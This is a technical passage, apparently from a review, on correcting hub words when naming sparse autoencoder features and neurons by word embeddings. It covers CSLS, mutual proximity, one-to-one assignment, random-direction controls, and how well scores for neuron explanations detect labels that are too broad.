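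The gains were much larger for whole sentences, which Conneau and colleagues represented as weighted averages of word vectors. With 200,000 candidate sentences, CSLS raised the share of correct first answers from 42.6% to 66.1% for English to Italian and from 53.5% to 69.5% for Italian to English. The sentence vectors had the same number of dimensions as the word vectors, so the number of dimensions alone doesn't determine how much a correction helps.

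### Evidence from image and video retrieval

Text-image retrieval is closer to feature labeling with CLIP, because it also compares vectors from two encoders. Chowdhury and colleagues report that their one-sided correction improved searches in both directions for CLIP and four other types of model, on the COCO and Flickr30K collections of captioned photographs.

Alquwayfili and colleagues tested CSLS on cluttered photographs whose captions name one small object. With SigLIP 2, rescoring alone raised the rate of correct first hits on COCO by 3.2 percentage points. The k-skewness fell from 2.35 to 1.80, and the share of photographs that no search retrieved fell from 1.6% to 0.4%. They also compared several corrections on held-out queries, after adding information from crops of each photograph. CSLS raised correct first hits from 48.7% to 51.5% on COCO and from 49.0% to 51.8% on Flickr30K. The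 one-sided correction and Sinkhorn normalization came within 0.9 points of CSLS on both datasets, so these results give little reason to prefer one of the three.

Sinkhorn normalization is Pan and colleagues' extension of inverted softmax. It alternates between rescaling the exponentiated scores to give every query the same total and rescaling them to give every candidate the same total, until both conditions hold. Rescaling a query's scores can't reorder its candidates, but it changes the penalties that the candidates receive in the next round. In searches for photographs with an off-the-shelf CLIP model, the rate of correct first hits on COCO rose from 30.5% to 38.6% with inverted softmax and to 40.8% with Sinkhorn normalization. On Flickr30K, it rose from 58.8% to 66.8% with inverted softmax and to 69.3% with Sinkhorn normalization, while k-skewness fell from 2.24 to 0.50 and 0.07, respectively.

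These large gains come from a favorable setting, in which the program uses all the test captions at once to calculate the penalties. A search engine receives its queries one at a time, so it needs a query bank, a separate collection of queries for estimating the penalties. When Pan and colleagues used captions from the Flickr30K training set as the bank, inverted softmax reached 65.1% and Sinkhorn normalization 66.3%. With the smaller validation set, the results were 63.5% and 64.4%.

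In *Whispers from the Neighbors*, Vo, Shoer and Penamakuri (2026) found a wider difference between the two settings. Their test had exactly one query per photograph. Inverted softmax and a related method added 7.4 to 10.0 points when they could use all the test queries, and Vo and colleagues note that these methods exploit the test's one-to-one structure. With a separate bank of COCO captions, the correction added only 1.7 to 2.1 points on COCO and slightly lowered accuracy on Flickr30K. Part of the larger gain therefore seems to come from that one-to-one structure. Feature labels don't have to match one to one, so we can't expect a similar gain for them.

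CSLS depended less on access to the test queries. Alquwayfili and colleagues measured a gain of 2.65 points with a separate bank and 2.80 with the test queries. Their data had one caption per photograph, and averaging over ten neighbors may benefit less from that structure than equalizing totals does.

Better accuracy doesn't prove that hubs were the problem, either. *Closing the Modality Gap in Zero-Shot HAR* (2026), a study on recognizing human activities from motion sensors, found that inverted softmax helped even though k-skewness never exceeded 1.0. The paper attributes the gain to a remaining modality gap that sent too many queries to some activities. Researchers should therefore measure both hubness and accuracy before and after a correction.

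### Which features should set the penalties

For feature labels, the natural query bank is the feature dictionary itself. All the features are available before labeling begins, so a program can calculate the penalties from them. It should use the full dictionary even if the researcher needs names for only a few features, because with a single feature in the bank, CSLS gives the same ranking as the plain cosine and inverted softmax gives every word a score of 1.

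A large querybank of the wrong kind can give worse results than no querybank. Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* for text searches of the MSR-VTT video collection. They tested banks of 5,000 captions from different sources and recorded how often the first video returned was correct. Without a correction, the rate was 14.9%.

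| Source of the query bank | CSLS | Inverted softmax | Dynamic inverted softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT training captions | 16.8% | 17.1% | 17.0% |
| Captions from a similar collection | 16.5% | 16.4% | 16.7% |
| Audio descriptions of films | 13.4% | 11.6% | 14.9% |
| MSR-VTT captions that retrieve few different videos | 14.4% | 12.3% | 14.9% |

The film descriptions retrieved only a small part of the video collection, so they couldn't reveal hubs in the rest of it. Bogolin and colleagues confirmed this explanation with the bank in the last row, which they drew from the right collection but chose for its poor coverage. A labeling program could have the same problem if it estimated word penalties from photograph embeddings and applied them to decoder vectors, or if it estimated them using only the features that respond to one topic.

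Dynamic inverted softmax is a safeguard that applies the correction only if the query's nearest candidate is also the nearest candidate of at least one query in the bank. Otherwise, it keeps the original ranking. The safeguard has no effect when the bank is the dictionary being labeled, because every feature is then in the bank and always meets the condition. A labeling program would need a stricter rule, such as correcting a label only if the word is the nearest one to an unusually large number of features.

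Dead features, which never activate on real inputs, can distort the penalties. Suppose the five-feature example also contained 95 dead features with a cosine of zero to every word. CSLS with k = 2 would give the same labels as before, because no word's two nearest features would be dead. With k = 100, however, the average cosine would fall to .017 for "graphics" and .007 for "zebra". Half the difference is less than .005, too little to overcome the .01 lead "graphics" has on f1, so the wrong label would return. A low β causes the same problem for inverted softmax. Dead features don't need names, so it makes sense to remove them before rescaling.

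Duplicate features raise the penalty of their correct word. If the example contained a second copy of f1, the penalty of "zebra" at k = 2 would rise from .21 to .30, and its lead over "graphics" on f1 would shrink from .135 to .045. Pooling SAEs from several training runs can produce many duplicates. Counting near-identical decoder vectors only once when calculating r(c) would keep them from raising the penalty. It would not help with features for different breeds of dog, which can share a correct label even when their vectors are too different to merge.

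### No direct test on SAE labels

No published study seems to have tested CSLS or inverted softmax on the labels of SAE features. Rao and colleagues, *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* and *Sparse CLIP* all choose words by uncorrected scores. *MedSAE* (2025), which interprets a model for medical images, uses a language model to summarize the activating images instead of choosing the nearest word, because a robust medical vocabulary is hard to build. For neurons, the penalty in CLIP-Dissect comes closest to a test.

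CSLS is worth trying because it improved accuracy in many translation and retrieval settings and has no temperature to tune. Those results don't show how often it would replace "graphics" with "zebra" and how often it would replace "dog" with "hound". CSLS adds little computation. For 8,192 features and 20,000 words, nearest-word naming already computes about 164 million cosines, and CSLS needs only the k highest in each word's column. A researcher could then compare the old and new words for each feature whose label changes.

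## Mutual proximity and one-to-one assignment

Mutual proximity is high only if two points are each closer to the other than to most other points. A hub is close to many points, so most of those points rank low among the hub's own neighbors and get a low score with it. One-to-one assignment is stricter because it lets each word label only one feature.

### Mutual proximity in a single set

Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues (2012), in *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space*, developed mutual proximity for searches within one collection, such as finding similar songs. For two objects x and y at distance d, it is the probability that a random object is farther than d from both of them:

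MP(x, y) = P(X > d and Y > d)

Here X is the distance from x to a random object and Y is the distance from y to the same object. A program can estimate mutual proximity by counting the objects that are farther from x than y is and farther from y than x is, then dividing by the size of the collection. Suppose y is the nearest neighbor of x among 1,000 objects, but 400 others are closer to y than x is. Those 400 aren't counted, so the mutual proximity of x and y can't exceed .60.

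Counting is expensive. A collection of n objects has about n² distances, and checking every third object for every pair takes about n³ steps. The Gaussian form assumes that the distances from each object follow a normal distribution, so the program needs only their mean and standard deviation. If it also treats X and Y as independent, the formula becomes a simple product:

MP(x, y) = P(X > d) × P(Y > d)

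In tests on 30 data sets, Schnitzer and colleagues found that this simplification worked about as well as counting. They also estimated each mean and standard deviation from only 30 random objects, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to n. This sampling gave similar accuracy but reduced hubness less.

### A version for features and words

The counting formula compares every third object with both x and y. This doesn't carry over to features and words, because a third feature's cosine with a word and its cosine with another feature are on different scales. The product form avoids the problem, since each side can have its own reference set:

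MP(f, c) = (share of the other words that score lower on f) × (share of the other features that score lower on c)

In a table with features as rows and words as columns, these are the row share and the column share. The products for the earlier example with five features and four words are as follows.

| Feature | zebra | sunglasses | fog | graphics | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | .67 | 0 | .25 | .25 | zebra |
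| f2 | .08 | .67 | 0 | .50 | sunglasses |
| f3 | .25 | 0 | .67 | 0 | fog |
| f4 | 0 | .50 | .17 | .75 | graphics |
| f5 | .08 | .08 | 0 | 1.00 | graphics |

All five labels are correct. On f1, "zebra" scores higher than two of the three other words, and no other feature scores as high on "zebra", so the product is 2/3 × 1. "Graphics" scores higher than all three other words on f1, but only one of the four other features scores lower on "graphics", so its product is 1 × 1/4. The Gaussian version also labels all five features correctly, and on f1 it gives "zebra" .81 and "graphics" .18.

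Mutual proximity removes only part of a hub's advantage. If a word gets the same bonus on every feature, its column share doesn't change, but its row share can still rise. "Graphics" still has a row share of 1 on all five features, and only its column share prevents it from being matched to f1, f2 and f3.

### Ties, large vocabularies and poor matches

With few words and features, the shares can take only a few values, so ties are common. On f1, "fog" and "graphics" tie at .25 although their cosines are .12 and .31. The calculation above counts only strictly lower scores, and counting each equal score as half would change some of the small values.

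Large vocabularies cause a different problem. If a word is in position r on the feature's list and the feature is in position q on the word's list, then for good matches among m words and n features,

MP ≈ 1 − (r − 1)/(m − 1) − (q − 1)/(n − 1)

With 20,000 words, dropping from first to second place on the feature's list lowers a word's score by only .00005. The column share can therefore outweigh a much better cosine, which disadvantages common concepts. Suppose 146 of 8,192 features represent dogs. The dog feature that scores lowest on "dog" has 145 features ahead of it, so "dog" gets .982 for that feature even if it is the feature's nearest word. The feature's 355th nearest word would score slightly higher if this feature were that word's best match.

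The Gaussian version handles this case better because it takes the size of the scores into account. Suppose "dog" scores .34 on all 146 features, while unrelated scores average .15 with a standard deviation of .03. A score of .34 is then 4.8 standard deviations above the average for "dog", and a word that fits no other feature would need a cosine of about .30 to replace it. The probabilities are so close to 1 that a program should compare their differences from 1 to avoid rounding errors.

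A high mutual proximity doesn't mean that a label is good either. We can extend the example with a sixth feature, for trumpets, and a fifth word, "ballot", which fits none of the features. The trumpet feature scores .29 on "graphics", .13 on "ballot" and at most .10 on the other words, and "ballot" scores .08 on the five old features. "Ballot" then has a mutual proximity of .75 with the trumpet feature and becomes its label. In the enlarged table, "zebra" also has a mutual proximity of .75 with f1, although its cosine is .30 rather than .13. Researchers should therefore use the original cosines to decide whether a feature should get a label at all.

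### Results on classification and music search

Schnitzer and colleagues tested mutual proximity by predicting each item's class from its five nearest neighbors. The table gives results for five of their collections. None of the published tests of mutual proximity described here matched features with words.

| Collection | Items | k-skewness before | k-skewness after | Correct before | Correct after |
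|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten numerals | 2,000 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| Movie reviews | 2,000 | 4.07 | 0.36 | 75.7% | 76.7% |
| Dexter (texts) | 300 | 4.22 | 0.58 | 80.3% | 90.0% |
| Mini Newsgroups | 2,000 | 5.14 | 0.60 | 65.6% | 68.4% |
| Music artists, from tweets | 969 | 14.63 | 1.79 | 26.6% | 50.8% |

Across all 30 data sets, average k-skewness fell from 2.5 to 0.29. Accuracy rose mainly where k-skewness had been above 1.4, and no data set had a statistically significant drop. Schnitzer and colleagues also tested a local method that, like CSLS, uses each point's average distance to its nearest neighbors. It left more hubness, with an average k-skewness of 0.94, but was about as accurate.

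In the nine collections with a k-skewness above 2, hubs belonged to the wrong class in 46.3% of their appearances on neighbor lists. Mutual proximity reduced this to 35.3%. Former antihubs that returned to the lists were in the wrong class 35.1% of the time, compared with 28.4% for all other items. If the same is true of words, bringing neglected words back into use will add some wrong labels along with the right ones.

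Schnitzer and colleagues also applied the sampled version to an Austrian radio station's music site, which had 11,229 songs and recommended five similar songs for each. The biggest hub fell from 242 recommendation lists to 70, and the share of songs that users could reach through recommendations rose from 72.6% to 86.2%.

Feldbauer and colleagues included mutual proximity in their scikit-hubness software because it was among the most successful of the twelve methods that two of them had compared on 50 data sets. In that survey, methods based on the number of neighbors two points share reduced hubness but often made classification worse. Scikit-hubness has exact and faster approximate versions of mutual proximity, and users can turn it on for a nearest-neighbor classifier with one extra setting.

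### Results on text embeddings

Nielsen and Hansen tested mutual proximity on embeddings from neural networks, which are more like the vectors used in feature labeling. They classified newsgroup posts, news stories and Yahoo Answers questions by their nearest neighbors. They also tested a correction called f-norm, which replaces the values in each dimension with random draws from a standard normal distribution, assigned in the same order as the original values, and then scales every vector to length 1. The table shows the results for one pretrained model, all-mpnet-base-v2, on the newsgroup posts.

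| Correction | Classification error | k-skewness | Robin Hood index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 11.53 | .37 |
| f-norm | 29.3% | 2.32 | .34 |
| Mutual proximity | 27.2% | 15.80 | .30 |
| f-norm, then mutual proximity | 27.2% | 1.98 | .30 |

F-norm removed most of the skewness but hardly changed the error. Mutual proximity reduced the error even though the blank posts mentioned earlier raised skewness. The other three pretrained models showed the same pattern. A fall in k-skewness is therefore poor evidence that a correction has improved the matches.

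The k-skewness before correction was a better guide. Nielsen and Hansen also trained 540 models, and the combined method reduced the error in every test where k-skewness had been above 3. On the news stories and Yahoo questions, where the pretrained models had a k-skewness of about 2, the method changed their error by at most 0.3 percentage points. The Robin Hood index would have been misleading, since it was higher for these two collections (.58 to .69) than for the newsgroup posts (.35 to .39).

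Peter and colleagues tested an approximate version on their 150 terms for piano playing. Professional musicians had grouped the terms by meaning, and these groups, together with listeners' descriptions of performances, determined which terms counted as correct neighbors. With corrections based on eight neighbors, k-skewness fell in all four models, from 1.13 to 0.44 in one and from 1.97 to 1.63 in another. The share of correct neighbors rose by about 20% (relative) for lists of about eight terms but fell for shorter lists.

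This is a concern for labeling, which usually keeps only the nearest word. However, the average pile had roughly eight terms, and the piles don't show which of them are closest in meaning. The reference is therefore less reliable for short lists, and the decline may be weak evidence about the quality of the nearest match.

### One-to-one assignment

Mutual proximity can still give several features the same label. One-to-one assignment uses each label at most once and selects the set of pairs with the highest total score. The Hungarian algorithm finds this set exactly, in time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of items.

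In the five-feature example, the best assignment pairs f1 with "zebra", f2 with "sunglasses", f3 with "fog" and f5 with "graphics", for a total of 1.24. This leaves f4 without a name, although "graphics" is equally correct for f4 and f5. The label goes to f5 only because giving it to f4 instead would lower the total to 1.23.

If the vocabulary has more words than there are features, f4 gets a wrong name instead. Suppose the vocabulary again includes "ballot", which scores .08 on every feature. Assigning "ballot" to f4 then gives the highest total, because any positive score adds to it. A minimum score would prevent this.

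Finding the best assignment is equivalent to subtracting a suitable amount from each word's scores and then giving every feature its highest-scoring word. In the original example, subtracting .36 for "graphics" and .12 for each of the other words works. "Zebra" then scores .18 on f1 and "graphics" scores −.05, while no word scores above zero on f4. CSLS and inverted softmax also subtract an amount for each word, but they don't keep increasing it until the word is the top match for only one feature.

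One-to-one assignment completely removes the effect of a hub's bonus if every word has to be used. Adding .20 to all the scores for "graphics" would then raise the total of every possible assignment by .20, so the best assignment would stay the same. But with 20,000 words and 8,192 features, most words go unused, and a bonus can determine which ones get used. Each hub can still label only one feature.

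### Optimal transport

Optimal transport relaxes the one-to-one rule. It treats each feature as an amount of weight to distribute among the words, sets a capacity for each word, and finds the distribution with the highest total similarity. The Sinkhorn normalization in the previous section solves a smoothed version in which all words receive equal weight. The table shows the results for the five-feature example when each word can label up to a given number of features.

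| Features allowed per word | Correct labels | Wrong labels | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Only a capacity of 2 gives five correct labels, because exactly two features represent graphics. With a capacity of 3, f2 also becomes "graphics", because its score for "graphics" is .03 higher than its score for "sunglasses". Researchers rarely know how many features share a concept, and that number is often what they want to find out.

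*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) uses optimal transport for a different purpose, to measure how similar two SAE features are. It represents each feature by the tokens that activate it most, weighted by activation strength, and each token by the language model's activations in one chosen layer. The distance between two features is the least work needed to move the weight from one feature's tokens to the other's. The method can therefore compare features from different layers, whose decoder vectors belong to different spaces.

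To test the matches, Cao and colleagues had a language model write a caption for each feature from its activating tokens and then judge whether the captions of matched features were similar. The table shows the share judged similar, based on 100 sampled pairs per comparison.

| Model and layers | Optimal transport | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layers 5 and 6 | 68.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-2, layers 5 and 11 | 23.2% | 22.2% |
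| GPT-2, layers 0 and 11 | 17.2% | 12.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layers 12 and 13 | 58.6% | 27.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layers 12 and 25 | 33.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layers 0 and 25 | 34.8% | 11.6% |

The gains are large for Gemma and small for GPT-2. The test may favor optimal transport, because both the captions and the distance depend on the activating tokens. A second test replaced features with their matches and measured how well the language model still predicted text. For Gemma, the methods performed almost equally well on this test.

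The method doesn't prevent hubs, because it matches each feature with its nearest counterpart and many features can share one. Cao and colleagues prove that a match is stable if the next-nearest counterpart is farther away by more than twice the largest error in any of the distances. This condition protects against errors from using a limited sample of tokens, but not against a hub that really is the nearest counterpart by this measure. Cao and colleagues didn't report how often features shared a counterpart.

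### When to allow only one feature per word

A one-to-one rule makes sense if each concept has only one feature. This is true of the last layer of an image classifier when the vocabulary consists of the class names, and of an artificial test in which a researcher plants one feature for each concept. Even then, if a class name is missing from the vocabulary, the algorithm may mislabel that class's neuron with a leftover word.

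A one-to-one rule is usually too strict for an SAE dictionary because several features can share a concept, as Klotz and colleagues' results with groups of features suggest. Even if a larger vocabulary had a separate name for each variety of a concept, the rule would still force exact duplicate features to have different names.

The case for one-to-one assignment is stronger when matching features between two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights, because a feature should have at most one true counterpart if neither SAE has split or duplicated it. One-to-one assignment made little difference in the comparisons of training runs described earlier, but those used a high similarity threshold. It would probably matter more with a low one.

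## Testing whether hubs have corrupted the labels

A correction can reduce hubness without improving the matches, so a researcher who suspects hubs has to examine the labels themselves. A sensible order is to count how often each label appears, compare the counts with controls, read the most frequent labels, have people rate the labels that a correction changed, and check that the correction kept the repeated labels that were correct.

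### Counting the labels

The first step is to count how many features received each word and compute the k-skewness and Gini coefficient of these counts, with k = 1. Neither number means much without a baseline. If a program labeled 8,192 features by drawing words at random from a vocabulary of 20,000, about 66% of the words would go unused, and the most frequent word would label about five features. The k-skewness would be about 1.6 and the Gini coefficient .71. The Gini coefficient is this high even without hubs because there are many more words than features.

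The counts should leave out dead features. Counting near-duplicate labels together also helps. If "photo", "photos" and "photograph" label 60 features each, none may stand out alone, but together they label 180.

### Comparing the counts with controls

A random draw gives every word the same chance of being chosen, which no real vocabulary does. A better baseline comes from using the same program and vocabulary to label directions that represent nothing. The first control is a set of as many random directions as there are features, drawn from a normal distribution with the features' mean and covariance (how much they vary in each direction), then scaled to length 1. The second control is the same except that its mean is zero. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used directions like those in the second control, but with the covariance of a language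 model's activations, to build SAEs with random parts.

The table gives invented counts for three words in a dictionary of 8,192 features.

| Word | Real features | Random, same mean and covariance | Random, mean of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| graphics | 310 | 290 | 12 |
| texture | 160 | 150 | 140 |
| dog | 146 | 4 | 3 |

"Graphics" is frequent only when the directions share the features' mean, so the likely cause is the bonus m · c, and centering should help. "Texture" stays frequent without the mean. Its scores probably vary more than those of other words because its vector lies along directions in which the features differ most. Centering doesn't change this, but CSLS penalizes words whose highest scores are unusually high. "Dog" is frequent only for the real features, which must have something in common that the mean and covariance don't capture. Those features could actually be about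 dogs, or "dog" could be a local hub for animal features.

These controls help to choose a correction, but they can't prove that a label is wrong. A word that correctly labels hundreds of features also gets a large bonus, so it can appear often in the first control. The random draws should be repeated several times, since a count that averages 12 will often differ from that average by 3 or 4 in a single draw.

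The third control is an untrained SAE, whose weights are random. It adds little for nearest-word naming, because its decoder vectors are another set of random directions. It is more useful when a program names features from the inputs that activate them, because an untrained SAE also responds to real inputs. If a word is as frequent in the untrained SAE's labels as in the trained SAE's, the trained SAE's features are probably not the reason the word is common.

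The label could still be correct in that case, because features with random parts can have recognizable inputs. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, had GPT-4o-mini describe 200 features from each, and tested how well GPT-4o-mini could use each description to tell activating passages from others. The average accuracy was .90 for an ordinary SAE and .88 for one whose decoder vectors had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. When the encoder stayed random, about 30% of features still scored above .7. They also compared the images that activate trained and untrained SAEs in four layers of CLIP. Some trained features in two of the layers showed clearer concepts, while many in the other two were ambiguous.

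Randomizing the model instead of the SAE gives a similar result. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that features from language models with random weights can get description scores surprisingly similar to those of features from trained models. In *SAEBench* (2025), the trained model scored only slightly higher than the random one. A high description score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

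### Reading the most frequent labels

The third step is to take perhaps 20 of the most frequent labels, draw 20 features at random for each, look at the inputs that activate those features, and sort the repeated labels by the causes described earlier. A label is probably a nuisance hub if the inputs have a clear concept and a better word in the vocabulary ranks just behind the label.

Features can correctly share a label because of feature splitting, in which a larger SAE divides a broad feature into several specific ones, or because they belong to what Zhang and colleagues call a feature family, a set of related features that tend to be active together.

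Twenty features per label are enough for a rough estimate. If "graphics" is wrong for 14 of the 20, it is probably wrong for 48% to 85% of all the features with that label.

The inputs should come from the whole range of activations and include some that don't activate the feature at all. If a researcher looks only at the images that activate a zebra feature most, the label "photo" is true of every one. The researcher can see that the label is too broad only by also looking at photographs that don't activate the feature.

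### Rating the labels that changed

The fourth step is to apply a correction and have people compare the old and new labels for each feature whose label changed. Raters see the inputs and both labels, with the labels in random order and no indication of which is new, and decide which fits better or whether the two are equally good. The inputs should be different from those the program used to choose the labels.

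Suppose a correction changes 200 of 8,192 labels, and raters find 120 of the new labels better, 60 worse and 20 equal. A sign test leaves out the ties and asks how likely such an uneven split would be if better and worse were equally probable. Of 180 labels, 90 should then be better, with a standard deviation of √180 / 2 = 6.7, so

z = (120 − 90) / 6.7 ≈ 4.5

A split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 100,000 tests. But the improvement is small, a net 60 labels, or 0.7% of the dictionary. If the researcher had instead rated 200 features chosen at random, only about five would have had a changed label, and the test would probably have detected no improvement.

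The total can also hide opposite effects. Here is one way the same 200 labels could divide by the word that the correction replaced.

| Old label | Changed | Better | Worse | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| graphics | 130 | 110 | 10 | 10 |
| dog | 60 | 5 | 48 | 7 |
| All others | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The correction works well for "graphics" and badly for "dog". Applying it only to "graphics" would improve a net 100 labels instead of 60. A researcher who finds such a pattern in the ratings should confirm it on another SAE, because some subgroup will often look bad by chance. The sign test also assumes that the ratings are independent, which is doubtful when many concern the same pair of words.

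Raters should also record whether each label is right. "Better" can mean that one wrong word replaced another that was even further off.

### Checking that correct repeats survived

The ratings reveal damage only among the labels that raters see, so the fifth step tests for it directly. Before applying the correction, the researcher collects features with a frequent label that people have confirmed, such as 50 features that represent dogs. Afterward, the researcher counts how many are still named "dog" or an equally good synonym. If only 20 are, the correction is too strong, however much it reduced the Gini coefficient.

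Researchers can test the labels without raters by adding several slightly altered copies of a correctly named feature to the dictionary and running the program again. The copies should all get the same name. One-to-one assignment always fails this test, and CSLS can fail it if k is small.

### Labels with known answers

Ratings are expensive, so researchers often test a method on neurons whose correct labels they already know. The most common choice is the output neurons of an image classifier, because each represents a known class. With its best similarity function, CLIP-Dissect gave 95.0% of these neurons the exact class name in its most favorable test.

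These neurons are an easy case and a misleading one for studying hubs. Each class has exactly one neuron, so a method that discourages repeated labels moves toward the right distribution, even if it would make the labels of an SAE with 146 dog features much worse. The class names also rarely include one another, so a label is unlikely to be too broad.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show how much the second point matters. They tested whether various scores rank correct pairs of neuron and name above incorrect ones, where 1 is a perfect result and guessing gives about 0. One score, the share of a neuron's activating images that show the named concept, achieved .9989 on the 1,000 output neurons of an ImageNet model. It fell to .0832 when they added 400 units for broader classes, along with their names. A broad name such as "animal" is true of every image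 that activates a dog neuron, so it gets the highest possible score. Another score, the correlation between activations and concept labels, fell only from .9998 to .9399.

With a small change, the output layer could also test whether a method keeps repeated labels when they are correct. A researcher could replace the names of ImageNet's 118 dog breeds with "dog", so that all 118 neurons would have the same correct label, and then measure the method's accuracy on them.

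Planted features give the researcher more control. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations by adding together about 20 directions at a time from a known set of 3,200 in 100 dimensions. They trained four types of SAE on these activations. When some directions were much more frequent than others, three of the types recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. A wrong label in such a test may therefore result from the SAE failing to recover a direction, not from the labeling. To test the labeling alone, the researcher can give the planted directions directly to the labeling program.

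The directions in this experiment were spread evenly over a sphere, so they had almost no shared mean and could not produce the hubs that a shared mean causes. A test for hubs would need to add a shared component to the planted features, give some words many features and others only one, and leave a few correct words out of the vocabulary.

The remaining option is to use data that people have annotated, such as the bird and object photographs that Klotz and colleagues used to match features with concepts. A program can compare a feature's activations directly with the annotations, without embedding any words, so hubs among word vectors can't affect the result. *From Knots to Knobs* (Spišák, Peška and colleagues, 2026) similarly labels the features of a recommendation model using descriptive item data that was not used in training. However, annotations cover far fewer concepts than a vocabulary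 of 20,000 words, and a feature may represent something that nobody annotated.

### Scores that miss a generic label

Comparing activations with annotations requires a score, and many common scores can't distinguish a correct label from one that is too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that is active on pets. Of six test images, the neuron is active on the two dogs and the cat, but not on the bear, the monkey or the flamingo.

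| Label | Activating images that fit the label (recall) | Images fitting the label that activate the neuron (precision) | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | .67 | 1 | .67 |
| cat | .33 | 1 | .33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | .5 | .5 |

Recall is the same for "pet" and "animal", and precision is the same for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Intersection over union (IoU) is highest only for "pet". IoU is the number of images that both activate the neuron and fit the label, divided by the number that do either. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity, so their recall and precision are the reverse of those used earlier in searches for a concept's feature.

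They turned this idea into two tests. The missing-labels test starts with the correct concept and deletes a random half of its positive annotations, which imitates a label that is too specific. The extra-labels test doubles the number of positive annotations by adding new ones to random inputs, which imitates a label that is too generic. A useful score should fall in both cases. The table shows how often it fell by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1), averaged over eight sets of neurons and other units from image and language models.

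| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fail |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |
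| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fail |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fail |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |
| Rank correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | Fail |
| Rank correlation, top-and-random sample | 80.0% | 59.8% | Fail |
| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | Unclear |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% | Unclear |

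AUC is the probability that a random activating input fits the label better than a random non-activating one. Inverse AUC is the probability that a random input with the concept activates the neuron more than one without it. AUPRC combines precision and recall over all thresholds. To pass, a score had to exceed 90% both here and in simulations with neurons that match their concept perfectly. WPMI, the score with a penalty for popular concepts, passed or failed depending on its settings. Inverse AUPRC failed only in simulations where half of all inputs contained the concept.

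The extra-labels test matters most for hubs. A hub such as "photo" or "graphics" can be true of most of a feature's top inputs. Raters who see only those inputs are measuring recall, which never fell in the extra-labels test. Most of the human studies of feature and neuron names described earlier showed raters only top inputs, so they could have missed generic labels. An unrelated hub such as "ballot" is easier to catch because it doesn't fit even the top inputs.

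Random extra annotations may seem artificial, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test on one model, using real broader classes instead. Each score passed or failed as it had before, although AUC detected the broader class for 52% of the neurons, compared with 17% for random additions.

Most failures occur because concepts are rare. If a neuron matches its concept perfectly and is active on a share γ of inputs, doubling the annotations lowers accuracy by γ. An SAE feature may be active on only 0.1% of inputs, and accuracy then falls by only 0.001. F1, however, falls by a third regardless of γ.

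Top-and-random sampling, which is common in scoring descriptions of language-model features, has a related weakness. It takes half of the test inputs from those that activate the feature most and half at random. Suppose a feature is active on 0.1% of inputs and its label fits these and another 0.1%. In 95% of tests, none of 50 random non-activating inputs will fit the label, so the label looks perfect although it is twice as broad as the feature. Oversampling the activating inputs is fine if the score corrects for it. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses oversampling with this correction to estimate how well a label fits across all inputs, at about a thirtieth of the cost of random sampling. A statistical model that combines several people's ratings cuts the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

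Of the scores that pass, cosine has a flaw that resembles hubness. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of a set of bird-concept neurons, cosine's ability to pick out the correct names fell from .90 to .04, while no other score changed. A neuron with a high average activation has a high cosine similarity to any concept that is nearly always present. Correlation avoids this problem because it subtracts the averages first. It also did best at ranking correct names above incorrect ones, averaging .88 over ten sets of units, compared with .67 for recall.

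### Testing a label with generated images

*CoSy*, an earlier attempt at an automatic test, needs no annotations. It uses a text-to-image model to generate 50 images of the label, then compares how strongly these images and a set of ordinary photographs activate the neuron. One score is the inverse AUC. The other is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation of the activations for the ordinary photographs.

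To check the method, the researchers applied it to 50 output neurons in each of four ImageNet models. The correct class names had an average AUC of .98 or .99, and randomly drawn names had .44 to .49, close to chance. This shows that the test can detect an unrelated label, but not that it can distinguish a correct label from a similar one.

Oikarinen and colleagues later found that it often can't when the label is too specific. Both of its scores did poorly on the missing-labels test, at 52.8% for inverse AUC and 59.8% for the mean activation difference (their version doesn't divide by the standard deviation). They attribute this to counting only the generated images as showing the concept. Many of the ordinary photographs may show it too, so a score has to be robust to missing labels to work in this setting.

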